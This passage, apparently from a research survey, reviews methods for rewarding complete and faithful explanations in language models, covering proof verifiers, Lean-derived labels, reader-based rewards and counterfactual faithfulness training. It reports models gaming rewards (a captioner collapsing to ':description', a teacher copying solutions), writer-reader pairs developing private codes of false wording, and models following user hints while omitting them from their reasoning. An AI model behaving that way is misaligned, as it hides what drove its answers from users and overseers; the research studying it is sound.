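In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) also used experts but asked them for more detail. For each of 888 proofs of university-level problems, experts analyzed the whole argument and separated fatal errors from those that a small correction or a little more justification could repair. The researchers then trained a verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs.

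They also used a model to check the verifier's criticisms, but had it compare them with the experts' analysis. This model can therefore penalize the verifier for missing a gap that the experts found, which DeepSeek's meta-verifier can't do. Rewarding the verifier for its reasons as well as its verdict raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%.

The final system checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. The table shows results on 94 proofs kept out of training. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so a verifier can't do well by accepting or rejecting everything.

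| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |
| Trained verifier | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Trained verifier, all eight checks must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Requiring all eight checks to accept a proof lowers the share of invalid proofs accepted only from 23% to 15%. If the checks were independent, all eight would almost never accept the same invalid proof, so the verifier tends to miss the same flaws each time. This is a problem for any method, including DeepSeek's, that labels a proof complete because repeated checks found no flaws.

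Kong and colleagues also examined GPT-5.5's mistakes on the full set of proofs. It wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, often treating conventional omissions as real errors. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs, and most of the flaws it missed were unfinished arguments or faulty reasoning, such as unjustified leaps. So GPT-5.5 was both too strict and too lenient about omissions. Changing its threshold for rejecting a proof wouldn't fix that, because it needs to get better at telling which omissions matter.

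GPT-5.5 rarely left an argument unfinished in its own proofs. According to the system's automatic verifier, only 2 of the model's 94 failed proofs had structural errors of this kind. Evidently, a model can overlook a mistake in someone else's proof even if it seldom makes that mistake itself.

### Taking labels from formal proofs

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from Lean, a proof assistant that mechanically checks proofs written in a formal language, instead of human labels. A model writes each step twice, once in ordinary language and once in Lean. It gets no feedback while writing, so its mistakes stay in. Lean then checks the formal steps in order. The ordinary-language steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and all later ones count as incorrect.

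A formal step can fail because of a mathematical error or bad Lean code, so a second model sorted the failures and the researchers kept only the mathematical ones. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labeled steps. A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on them learned to check ordinary proofs without any formal code. On 200 new proofs, it labeled every step correctly 74.7% of the time, up from 48.2%. The same model reached 60.3% after equally long training on PRM800K, a human-labeled dataset.

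Such labels can teach a verifier to catch an incomplete proof. One test proof was supposed to show that two different numbers with a certain property exist. It makes steady progress for 19 steps and then stops without producing the numbers. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and two other commercial models accepted every step. A version of the Lean-trained verifier that had been trained for longer rejected the last step.

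The labels contain many errors, though. The most common type of flaw in the data is an unjustified assumption, a claim with no support from earlier steps. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 steps with this label and judged 13 correct and justified. A step can be fine in ordinary language while its Lean version fails for technical reasons. The trained verifier also did only slightly better than random choice at picking a correct proof from 16 candidates for an olympiad problem (35.9% compared with 32.4%).

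The Lean-trained verifier scored lower than the PRM800K one (74.9 against 83.0) on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think the main reason is a difference in standards. Their labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. They haven't tested this explanation directly. If it is right, applying the same standard can lower a verifier's score on one test and raise it on another.

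### Checking proofs in late 2026

Grading a proof is much easier with a reference solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) used 1,000 olympiad proofs with human grades and found that a cheap model is good enough for pass-or-fail grading when it is given the reference solution.

Grading proofs is much harder without a reference solution and a marking scheme. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), experts planted errors in solutions to six olympiad problems, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs. Proofs were graded from 0 to 7, and agreement between graders was measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two experts agreed at 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best model reached 0.53 with neither. A marking scheme lists what a complete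 proof needs, so a model without one has to work that out, as the verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* does. The sample is small, and some of the models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer among the best, so current models may do better.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ask models for formal proofs in Lean and still avoid using language models to grade full proofs on MathArena, their website for comparing models at mathematics. Their September 2026 test has 53 recent research results, chosen partly because a Lean proof seemed feasible. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 47.2%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 35.8%, although it got over 90% of the final answers right on a separate set of research questions that month. Formal checking is reliable, but models can't yet produce a formal proof of everything they can solve.

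Dekoninck and colleagues also found that the best models have become more honest about failure. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to prove false statements, none of its 168 responses claimed to have done so. This honesty spares people from checking many bad proofs, but the result doesn't show whether the model's proofs of true statements include every step.

### Which conditions does mathematics have?

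Proofs have been easier to score because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a gap, experts can point to specific gaps, and formal checkers can settle some disputed cases. Explanations in other fields only partly share these advantages.

Even in mathematics, the agreement has limits. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, call a proof complete if each step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard mathematical fact, but what counts as standard depends on the reader. They note that an expert may prefer a compressed proof, while a novice needs the steps that the expert would skip. A student might lose half the marks for the gap in the $\sqrt2$ proof, while the same gap might go unmentioned in a research paper. Competitions reduce this uncertainty by assuming that the reader is a strict examiner. DeepSeek's scoring instructions did much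 the same, and even required a proof of any result that a solution cites from a paper.

Law has part of such a standard. A negligence claim, for example, generally has to establish duty, breach, causation and damage, so an argument that omits causation is clearly incomplete. It is less clear how much reasoning each element needs. The annotators' ratings of comprehensiveness in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* were too similar to be much use for training a verifier. Asking lawyers to name the missing element instead might produce more useful labels.

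In medicine, how well the approach used for proofs would carry over depends on the task. For a note about a consultation, physicians can use the transcript to mark which important findings are missing. Fox and colleagues only prompted general models to look for such omissions. Training a verifier on physicians' marks, with a second model to check its criticisms, would more closely parallel the work on proofs. Medical advice is harder because there is no transcript to check it against, so someone has to write a separate standard for each conversation, as physicians did for HealthBench.

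Everyday questions usually don't belong to a profession with a shared standard for how complete an explanation should be. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' study, crowdworkers agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on whether an explanation had enough information. Specifying the reader would help, but raters would still have to guess what that reader knows.

### Formal checks outside mathematics

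Formal checking can work for some arguments in ordinary language. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) describes PROOF-R1, a system that trains language models on logic problems written in English. It translates the models' reasoning into formal logic and tests whether each step follows. A step passes if a solver finds that its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Training with these checks improved both the models' answers and the share of their steps that passed.

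GPT-3's taxi rationale would fail this kind of check, just as it would fail ReCEval's strict test. To pass, it would have to state that an ocean lies in between, that taxis need roads, and that no road crosses the ocean.

Lean is just as strict, but its users share a large library of definitions and theorems that a proof can use without establishing them again. Everyday reasoning has no comparable library of things that everyone may take for granted. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* lists unstated background knowledge and ambiguity among the features of ordinary language that its test problems leave out. These two features make completeness hard to judge in the taxi rationale.

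A program can check parts of some informal explanations. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest using test suites for code and simulators for science to label such parts. For example, a program could verify that an explanation of a software bug identifies the right line, but not that it tells the reader everything needed to understand the bug.

DeepSeek also used written judgments to train its V4 models on hard-to-verify tasks, according to Kili Technology, a company that supplies training data. The judgments came from a generative reward model instead of one that outputs only a number. This reduced the need for human labels, though the developers still needed data with rubrics. The result suggests that the approach is useful beyond proofs, but does not show whether it makes explanations more complete.

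The check on criticisms may be the easiest part to transfer. Shao and colleagues found that confirming a reported problem is easier for a model than finding one. Suppose a verifier objects that the taxi rationale never mentions an ocean. A second model can easily confirm that the word is missing, but judging whether the reader needs that word would be harder.

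## Can an explanation be scored by what a reader can do with it?

A verifier that penalizes an explanation for not mentioning the ocean still has to estimate whether the reader needs that step. Developers can instead give the explanation to a reader and measure what the reader can then do. If people answer the taxi question correctly after reading GPT-3's rationale but not before, the rationale contained enough for them, even if a judge would say that it skips a step.

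### Do rationales help people answer questions?

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, ran this test with crowdworkers. Five workers answered each question from StrategyQA or OpenBookQA, read a model's rationale, and answered again, with the majority answer counting. A rationale was "useful" if the answer went from wrong to right, and "not useful" if the answer was wrong after reading. If the answer was right both times, the result was "unsure", because the workers may not have needed the rationale.

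| Source of the rationales | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, three models | 15.3% | 54.9% | 29.9% |
| StrategyQA, three models | 17.8% | 35.0% | 47.2% |
| StrategyQA, GPT-3 only | 20.3% | 25.8% | 53.9% |
| StrategyQA, T5-Large only | 15.1% | 44.1% | 40.8% |

"Not useful" includes rationales that failed to correct a wrong answer and rationales that led people to abandon a right one. T5-Large answered more StrategyQA questions correctly than the other two models, but its rationales left people with the wrong answer most often. Across the three models, the accuracy of a model's answer was almost unrelated to the usefulness of its rationale (0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1). A rationale's similarity to a human-written one was no more closely related to its usefulness.

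The test can expose a gap in an explanation that nobody has identified. One question was whether the gods Apollo and Baldur have similar interests, and the correct answer was yes. The rationale described Apollo as the god of the sun and the arts and Baldur as the god of light and peace, but it didn't connect the sun with light, and the workers still got the question wrong.

But the test doesn't check whether a rationale is true. Another question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The rationale dated the start of that movement to the late 1600s, more than 200 years too early, but it counted as useful because the workers switched to the right answer.

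Asking people whether an explanation helped would be easier than testing what they can do with it, but it measures something different. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, a 2026 study, people rated explanations most helpful when a model had written them after the fact, independently of the reasoning behind the answer. People who found a model's reasoning helpful also tended to believe its answer, whether or not the answer was right. Those who found it unhelpful trusted the answer less, which helped them because most of those answers were wrong.

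Readers' actions can also show how an explanation fails. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) scores explanations of how to get somewhere by simulating a listener who knows only part of the route. The score depends on whether the listener arrives, how often they replan, and how direct their path is. Overly compressed explanations left out necessary details, so the listener had to search. The scores also predicted which explanations people rated as helpful, so in this case people did value the details a traveler needs.

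### Replacing the crowdworkers with a model

Training a policy requires many thousands of scores, too many to collect from people. Joshi and colleagues therefore looked for a test they could run with a model instead. They used GPT-3 to write related questions for each StrategyQA question, and people checked the generated questions. Some reworded the original, some changed it so that the answer flipped, and others required similar reasoning. Useful rationales also helped people answer these related questions.

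Testing readers on related questions makes it harder for an explanation to score well by leaking the answer. A flipped version of the taxi question, for example, might ask about someone in Brooklyn. "The answer is no" would help a reader with the original question but mislead them on the flipped one.

The automatic score, GEN-U, uses two small language models. One answers each related question without the rationale and the other answers with it:

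$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{wrong without the rationale, right with it} \\ 0 & \text{right both times} \\ -1 & \text{wrong with the rationale.} \end{cases}$$

The rationale receives the most common score across its related questions. GEN-U's correlation with usefulness to people was 0.23, much higher than the 0.04 for the older measures but still weak.

Joshi and colleagues then trained T5-Large on GEN-U with Quark, the control-token method that MaRio extends. The share of useful rationales rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share that left people with a wrong answer fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. With about 460 test questions, these changes amount to roughly nine more useful rationales and 18 fewer that left people with a wrong answer, so chance could explain much of the difference. The model's own accuracy dropped by two points.

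### Training a teacher on a student's predictions

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, used a more detailed signal from the reader. They trained a policy, the teacher, to write explanations for another model, the student. The teacher receives a problem and its full written solution, and explains how to get from one to the other. The student then reads the problem and the explanation, and the reward depends partly on the probability the student assigns to the known solution.

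MaRio's consistency reward also used a second model's probability for the right answer, but here the student has to predict every token of a worked solution. Let $q$ be the problem, $t$ the explanation and $s$ the solution, and let $\pi_S$ be the student's probabilities. The first part of the reward is

$$r_{\text{solution}} = \operatorname{avg}\,\log \pi_S(s \mid t, q) + \alpha \min\,\log \pi_S(s \mid t, q),$$

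where the average and minimum are over the tokens of the solution and $\alpha = 0.01$. The minimum stops a long solution from hiding one unexplained part. In a solution of 500 tokens, a single token with a log probability of −5 lowers the average by only 0.01, but the minimum term lowers the reward by another 0.05.

The second part measures how surprising the explanation itself is to the student. At each token of the explanation, it compares the teacher's predictions $\pi_T$, made with the solution in view, with the student's predictions, made from the problem and the explanation so far:

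$$r_{\text{surprise}} = \operatorname{avg}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S) + \alpha \max\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S).$$

The complete reward is

$$r = r_{\text{solution}} - \lambda\, r_{\text{surprise}}, \qquad \lambda = 3.$$

The penalty for surprise discourages the teacher from copying the solution into the explanation, because the student is unlikely to predict those words from the problem alone. It can also catch an explanation that jumps to a conclusion, because the teacher can easily predict the conclusion after seeing the solution, but the student can't.

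Suppose the known solution to the taxi question is "No. A taxi cannot cross the Pacific." The full explanation in the table mentions New York, the ocean and the need for roads. All the numbers are invented.

| Explanation | Log probability of solution: average, minimum | Surprise: average, maximum | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | −0.10, −0.5 | 0.10, 1.5 | −0.45 |
| GPT-3's two facts, no ocean | −0.40, −3.0 | 0.15, 3.0 | −0.97 |
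| A copy of the solution | −0.02, −0.1 | 0.60, 4.0 | −1.94 |

The full explanation scores $(-0.10 - 0.005) - 3 \times (0.10 + 0.015) = -0.45$. GPT-3's facts score lower mainly because they don't prepare the student for the word "Pacific". Without the penalty for surprise, the copied solution would score highest at −0.02, ahead of the full explanation at −0.11.

### Did the students learn more?

The teacher had 7 billion parameters and trained on about 17,000 math and coding problems. Cetin and colleagues then used its explanations to train new students. They compared these with students trained on reasoning that DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, had produced and another model had cleaned up. The table gives average accuracy on two sets of competition math problems and GPQA-Diamond.

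| Student | Explanations from | 1,000 problems | 17,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | DeepSeek R1 | 42.4 | 46.6 |
| 7 billion parameters | Trained teacher | 47.4 | 49.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | DeepSeek R1 | 65.6 | 71.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | Trained teacher | 71.4 | 73.2 |

The lead of 49.5 over 46.6 is somewhat uncertain, because one of the three tests has only 30 problems and the better student solved just one more of them than the other did. But the teacher's explanations did better in all four comparisons, which is less likely to be luck.

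A separate experiment tested the reward more directly. Before the reinforcement learning, the teacher wrote 16 explanations for each problem, and the researchers ranked them by reward. They trained one student on the top-ranked explanation for each problem, another on the second-ranked, and so on. The correlation between the explanations' rank and the student's performance was 0.89.

Removing parts of the reward had the expected effects. Without the penalty for surprise, the teacher learned to repeat the solution, and students trained on its explanations averaged 34.1, compared with 39.2 for untrained students. Without the minimum and maximum terms, the explanations grew to almost twice the length of R1's. A longer explanation spreads a difficult step over more tokens, so the average surprise falls even if the step is no easier to follow. Students trained on these padded explanations still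 averaged 47.4.

These results measure how well student models solve problems, so they are only indirect evidence that the explanations left out fewer steps. The full reward did produce explanations 39% longer than R1's, often with extra checks of the answer. Some of that text may help train a model but be unnecessary for a reader.

### Hiding the decision from the explainer

Another way to prevent leakage is to hide the answer from the model that writes the explanation. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this for decisions made by other systems, such as a program that controls units in the strategy game StarCraft II. The explainer sees the situation but not the decision, and writes reasoning that could lead to one. Reader models then estimate how likely each possible decision is.

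Each sentence receives a reward equal to the change it makes in the reader's score for the true decision, and a bonus is added at the end if the reader's top choice is right. Because individual readers are unreliable, the researchers trained another model on the estimates of three readers and used its scores as the reward. Using the readers' scores directly gave results 7 to 12 percentage points lower.

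GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, could infer the StarCraft decision from 76.4% of the explanations, compared with 58.2% of those from an explainer trained only to imitate examples. On math word problems, the figures were 80.4% and 66.7%. People identified the right answer from the math explanations 89.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the better of two alternative methods. The human sample was small, with 45 participants who each reviewed three items.

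An explainer that can't see the decision can still guess and state it, so the researchers masked any stated decision before giving the explanation to GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 2 to 4 points, so it was mostly using the reasoning.

However, the explainer can score higher just by reaching the right decision more often. In one medical example, it argued for the wrong option before training and the right one afterward. The reader's accuracy rose because the explainer had changed its answer, which isn't evidence that it now explains an answer more fully. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes the related point that text can help predict a decision without explaining how it came about. Asking readers to predict a model's own behavior tests faithfulness, which is a separate question.

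### Answering questions about a picture

For image captions, researchers have used a reader to reward completeness itself. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, define the goal in terms of two sets of facts, $B_x$ for those in the image and $B_y$ for those in the caption:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{|B_x \cap B_y|}{|B_x|}, \qquad \text{correctness} = \frac{|B_x \cap B_y|}{|B_y|}.$$

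Nobody can list every fact in an image, so several models wrote an average of about ten questions per image. The completeness reward is the share of these questions that a reader model answers correctly from the caption alone. Like Wu and colleagues' reward for factual answers, it tests information completeness, but it doesn't need annotators.

*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of reward, which first appeared in *CapRL* (2025). The captioner never sees the questions, so it has to include anything that might come up. One question per image therefore gave most of the improvement, raising the average score on five tests from 40.6 to 48.0. Three questions per image raised it to 48.5.

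A reader might answer some questions without the caption, for instance by guessing that a banana is yellow. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues keep a question only if a strong model answers it correctly with the image and incorrectly without it.

Their 3-billion-parameter captioner improved from 39.9 to 48.3 on a larger set of tests, matching a 72-billion-parameter model. Those tests work much like the reward, but a separate measure of coverage also rose, from 59.3 to 73.7. Judges' scores worked less well as rewards. One judge's scores favored short captions so strongly that the captioner eventually wrote only ":description", while another's favored long passages with little connection to the image.

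Scoring captions by question answering can reward length, since a longer caption is more likely to contain the answer to any given question. Without a length penalty, over 30% of captions in one experiment were so long that they were cut off. The researchers began reducing a length bonus at 2,048 tokens and removed it entirely at 3,072.

False details also go unpenalized if the questions don't cover them. Tang and colleagues found that correctness fell late in training while the completeness reward kept rising, so they added a correctness reward, which is computed by breaking the caption into claims and checking each one against the image. On images containing text, a reader could answer 50.2% of the questions before training. Rewarding only correctness lowered this to 40.5%, much as the factuality reward led to the short Venus rationale. Combining the two rewards raised it to 55.3% and slightly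 improved correctness.

It would be difficult to use this method for the taxi rationale. Someone would have to write questions such as "What lies between Tokyo and New York?", which amounts to writing a rubric, and they could just as easily forget the ocean. The filter would also discard that question, the only one that tests for the missing step, because a language model can answer it without reading the rationale. Captions are easier because a reader can't know what is in an image unless the caption describes it.

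### Rebuilding the original from its description

If a description is complete, a reader should be able to rebuild the original from it, so completeness can be tested without writing any questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description. The researchers train the two models together, rewarding accurate reconstruction, and report that the descriptions became more informative over training.

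However, a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the individual details of a description are correct. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested a publicly released pair of such models, whose reconstructions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then made specific claims in the descriptions false, one at a time. Only about 2% of the 1,517 changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. The test probably misses some claims that matter, but the score evidently depended mostly on the general topic.

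In small artificial settings where Dingeto knew the true content, training the writer and reader together also led to private codes, in which the writer used false wording that its reader had learned to interpret. This happened in all five runs with standard training. When Dingeto substituted a reader that had trained separately, the codes mostly stopped working, but true claims remained informative.

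A developer training a policy to write rationales should test the rationales on a reader that hasn't trained with the policy. Cetin and colleagues kept the student fixed while the teacher trained, so the two couldn't develop a code together, but a teacher could still learn to exploit a fixed student's quirks.

### How much should the reader know?

The invented scores for the taxi question are based on a student that wouldn't think of the Pacific on its own. A strong student would fill the gap, as a strong judge does, so the two explanations would score about the same.

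Comparing the reader's performance before and after the explanation doesn't solve this, because it subtracts the same amount from both explanations' scores. The fuller one still has no advantage.

A weak reader has the opposite effect. It may answer incorrectly unless the explanation states that a taxi is a car or that Tokyo is in Japan, so a policy trained on its answers would learn to include such facts, which most adults would consider padding. The best reader would have the same gaps in knowledge as the intended reader, but such a model is hard to find. Even a small model may be better at geography than most adults but worse at reasoning that they find easy.

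Cetin and colleagues found that the reward changed little when they used a student with different training. But both students had 7 billion parameters and came from the same model family, so this was a weak test. Explanations written for a 7-billion-parameter student also helped one with 32 billion, which is more encouraging.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses weaker models as readers. It shows them increasing portions of a stronger model's reasoning and checks when they can reach the right answer. Reasoning that gives the answer in its first step would help them immediately, so a second measure checks whether later steps help too. A taxi rationale whose facts gradually lead to "no" would score higher on such a measure than one that opens with "no".

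Developers could also use several readers to score an explanation. *Sherpa* (2026) trains a teacher to tutor different types of student through conversation, and rewards it for the rise in the student's success rate. The student's replies can show the teacher what is still unclear. A model that writes a rationale gets no replies, so the rationale would have to suit a range of readers from the start, even though a sentence that helps one reader may be unnecessary for another.

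Most of these rewards also require a known right answer, which math problems and quiz questions have but many requests for advice don't. A known answer gives some protection against the kind of persuasion that Wen and colleagues observed, because an explanation that leads the reader to a wrong answer loses reward. But this protection applies only during training. Cetin and colleagues' teacher learned to make whatever solution it receives seem likely, so it might well write a convincing explanation for a wrong solution if given one.

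### Is help to a model also help to a person?

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri et al., 2025) reports that people found DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces the most demanding and frustrating to read, though these traces were the best for training models. Their cognitive load was 4.59 out of five. The traces that people found easiest to interpret improved the models' accuracy least.

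That comparison is about what models learn from training on many texts, so it is less relevant to a reward based on whether a reader can use a single explanation. The evidence for that kind of reward is more favorable. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) found that people also seemed to prefer explanations that worked more consistently across different models. In the StarCraft and math study, the rewards came from model readers, but the explanations also helped people identify the right answers to math problems. The main evidence against such a reward is GEN-U's correlation of 0.23 with human usefulness, which was measured with reader models that are very small by current standards.

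Developers could use a model reader for the thousands of scores that training needs and occasionally repeat Joshi and colleagues' test with people. Participants would only have to answer questions before and after reading, not judge whether a step was missing. If the model reader's scores kept rising while people's answers stopped improving, the policy would probably be learning to help only the model reader.

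## Can training make an explanation a fuller account of the model's own decision?

A rationale with no missing steps can still leave out what decided the model's answer. Suppose the prompt for the taxi question ends with "I think the answer is no," and the model answers "no," giving the ocean as the reason. If deleting the user's opinion from the prompt changes the answer to "yes," that opinion decided the answer, but the rationale doesn't mention it.

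Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe a similar but unplanned case. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and in its reasoning it cited the show's popularity. The show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

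No rater could detect this omission from the text, because popularity is a good reason to pick a show. A reward for this part of faithfulness has to be based on the model's behavior. Developers can change the prompt, record the model's new answer, and check whether someone who had read the explanation could have predicted it. Researchers use the term counterfactual simulatability for how well an explanation supports such predictions.

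### Rewarding reasoning that makes the model predictable

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use this property as a reward. Their method trains the chain of thought that a model writes before it answers:

1. A program adds a hint to a question with two possible answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors one of them.
2. The model answers the question with the hint and without it.
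3. A second model, the simulator, reads the version with the hint, the chain of thought and the answer. It then predicts what the model answered without the hint.
4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the chain of thought to state the hint's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Training makes the successful texts more probable and the failed ones less probable. The process then repeats, for up to six rounds.

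Write $x$ for the question with the hint, $r$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer. Let $x'$ be the question without the hint and $y'$ the model's answer to it. If $g$ is the simulator's prediction, the score is

$$F(r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g(x, r, y, x') = y' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The simulator also makes a prediction without seeing the reasoning. If seeing the reasoning changes whether its prediction is correct, the example gets a weight of 5 in training.

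In one example, a user ate the last donut, which their husband had been saving for the morning, and asked whether it was really a big deal. The prompt ended with the user's opinion that it wasn't. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B answered "no", but it answered "yes" when that opinion was left out. Before training, the model reasoned only that taking a donut was minor. That gives a simulator no reason to expect a "yes", so the score is 0. After training, the model argued for "yes", then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered "no". A simulator can now predict the "yes", so the score is 1.

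The model's reasoning became a fuller account of its decision, but the answer didn't improve, and the reward doesn't require it to. Another question asked how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive, and a planted comment marked "four times as much" as correct. The trained model worked out that the pull would only double and noted that the comment seemed wrong, but still answered "four times as much."

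The reward could even make a model more likely to follow hints. A simulator that can't see the reasoning is usually wrong about the model's answer only when the hint has changed it, so the extra weight goes mostly to examples in which the model followed a hint. Hase and Potts found that a weight of 5 kept the influence of hints roughly constant in large models, but higher weights could increase it.

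### Large gains for hints, small gains for other changes

For hints, Hase and Potts measure success by multiplying two rates and taking the square root. The first rate is how often the simulator detects that a hint changed the answer, and the second is how often it correctly finds that a hint had no influence. Rates of 80% and 95% give a score of 87, while reasoning that always attributes the answer to the hint, or never does, scores 0.

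Training raised this score by about 35 points for GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. Prompting for faithful reasoning helped much less. With another large model, the best prompt, which described the whole test, raised the score by 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

Rewriting the bad explanations accounted for much of the success. With rewriting, training reached a score of 78 in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone, which sampled eight chains of thought per question, took more than ten. On kinds of hints that weren't in the training data, the scores were 81 with rewriting and about 67 without it. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 to 187 words, while rewriting left it at 133. Rewriting probably worked better because it supplies a mention of the hint,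 whereas reinforcement learning can only strengthen one the model happens to write.

The method worked less well for more general changes, where a language model wrote related questions, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points on average. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from the reasoning. There was no gain on MMLU.

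Another experiment suggests why. Hase and Potts put the hint in the changed question instead of the original, so the model had to describe how it would respond to a hint before receiving it, with no information about which hint that would be. General changes to the question pose the same problem. Mentioning the ocean would help someone predict the model's answer about a taxi from London, but not about a seaplane from Tokyo. An explanation that covered every possible change would be much like Railton's ideal explanatory text, and far too long to read.

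Training also did little for hints that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34 to 72 for ordinary hints but only from 53 to 57 for these. The researchers had trained the model directly on these hints, and it learned the training examples perfectly but hardly improved on new questions. They suggest the model may have trouble with negation.

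### Rewarding an explanation written after the answer

Rewarding how a model's working reasoning looks could make that reasoning less informative, because the model may learn to write what scores well instead of what it uses to reach the answer. Developers can avoid some of this risk by rewarding a separate rationale written for a reader, without rewarding the working reasoning, which then remains available as a check. But the same model writes both texts, so training on one may still change the other.

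Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward only explanations that come after the decision. In their example, the model has to say why Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers "to be helpful". When the researchers insert "secretly", the answer might become "to take credit". The explanation earns 1 if it mentions an inserted word that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Unlike many rubrics, this reward therefore doesn't favor explanations that mention everything.

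Unlike MaRio's consistency reward, this one doesn't depend on how well the explanation supports the right answer.

Cheah and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models and measured the correlation between how much a word influenced the model's decision and whether the explanation mentioned it. For inserted words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 and 0.40 for Qwen3. The models also improved when the insertion was a user's opinion, and on datasets they hadn't trained on.

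Other versions of the models learned from yes-or-no labels to predict whether an inserted word had changed their answer, and they did so about as well. But when asked for an explanation, they often still wrote that the word had no effect. Being able to predict an influence evidently doesn't lead a model to report it, so training needs to reward the explanation itself.

But training on one kind of insertion carried over to the other only weakly, and only for one model in one direction. The explanations also became shorter, especially when the inserted word had made no difference, because a short text is less likely to mention something it shouldn't. Cheah and colleagues warn that this may remove context that people need. A developer who also wants explanations to cover the full argument would have to reward that separately.

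Another problem is that the labels came from the original model, and a word that affected its answer may stop doing so during training. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from the model's decisions moving towards the old labels.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on outdated labels can still learn to describe their current behavior. They trained models to state how removing a hint or other cue would change their answer, again using labels from before training. The models' behavior shifted only slightly during training because a KL penalty kept it close to the original. When the old labels and the current behavior disagreed, the models described their current behavior 79% of the time for hints in exam questions, 82% for judgments of personal conflicts and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, their descriptions matched the old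 behavior better than the new.

### Explaining behavior that nobody planned

Explanations are easy to test with planted hints because the researchers know what the explanation should mention. Karvonen and colleagues wanted explanations of behavior whose causes they didn't know in advance. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and samples 30 responses to each. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for surprising behavior and then tests possible causes by editing the prompt 5 to 15 times. A judge checks whether the results support the second model's explanation.

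For example, when asked to explain some animation code, Gemma-3-27B wrote in 26 of 30 responses that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused most of the mistakes.

Each investigation provides two kinds of training data. The first is a set of yes-or-no questions about single edits, such as whether renaming the inputs would change the answer. The correct answer is "yes" if the edit changed the frequency of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points in the experiments, and "no" if the change was 15 points or less. The second is the written explanation, which may be partly wrong or miss a cause.

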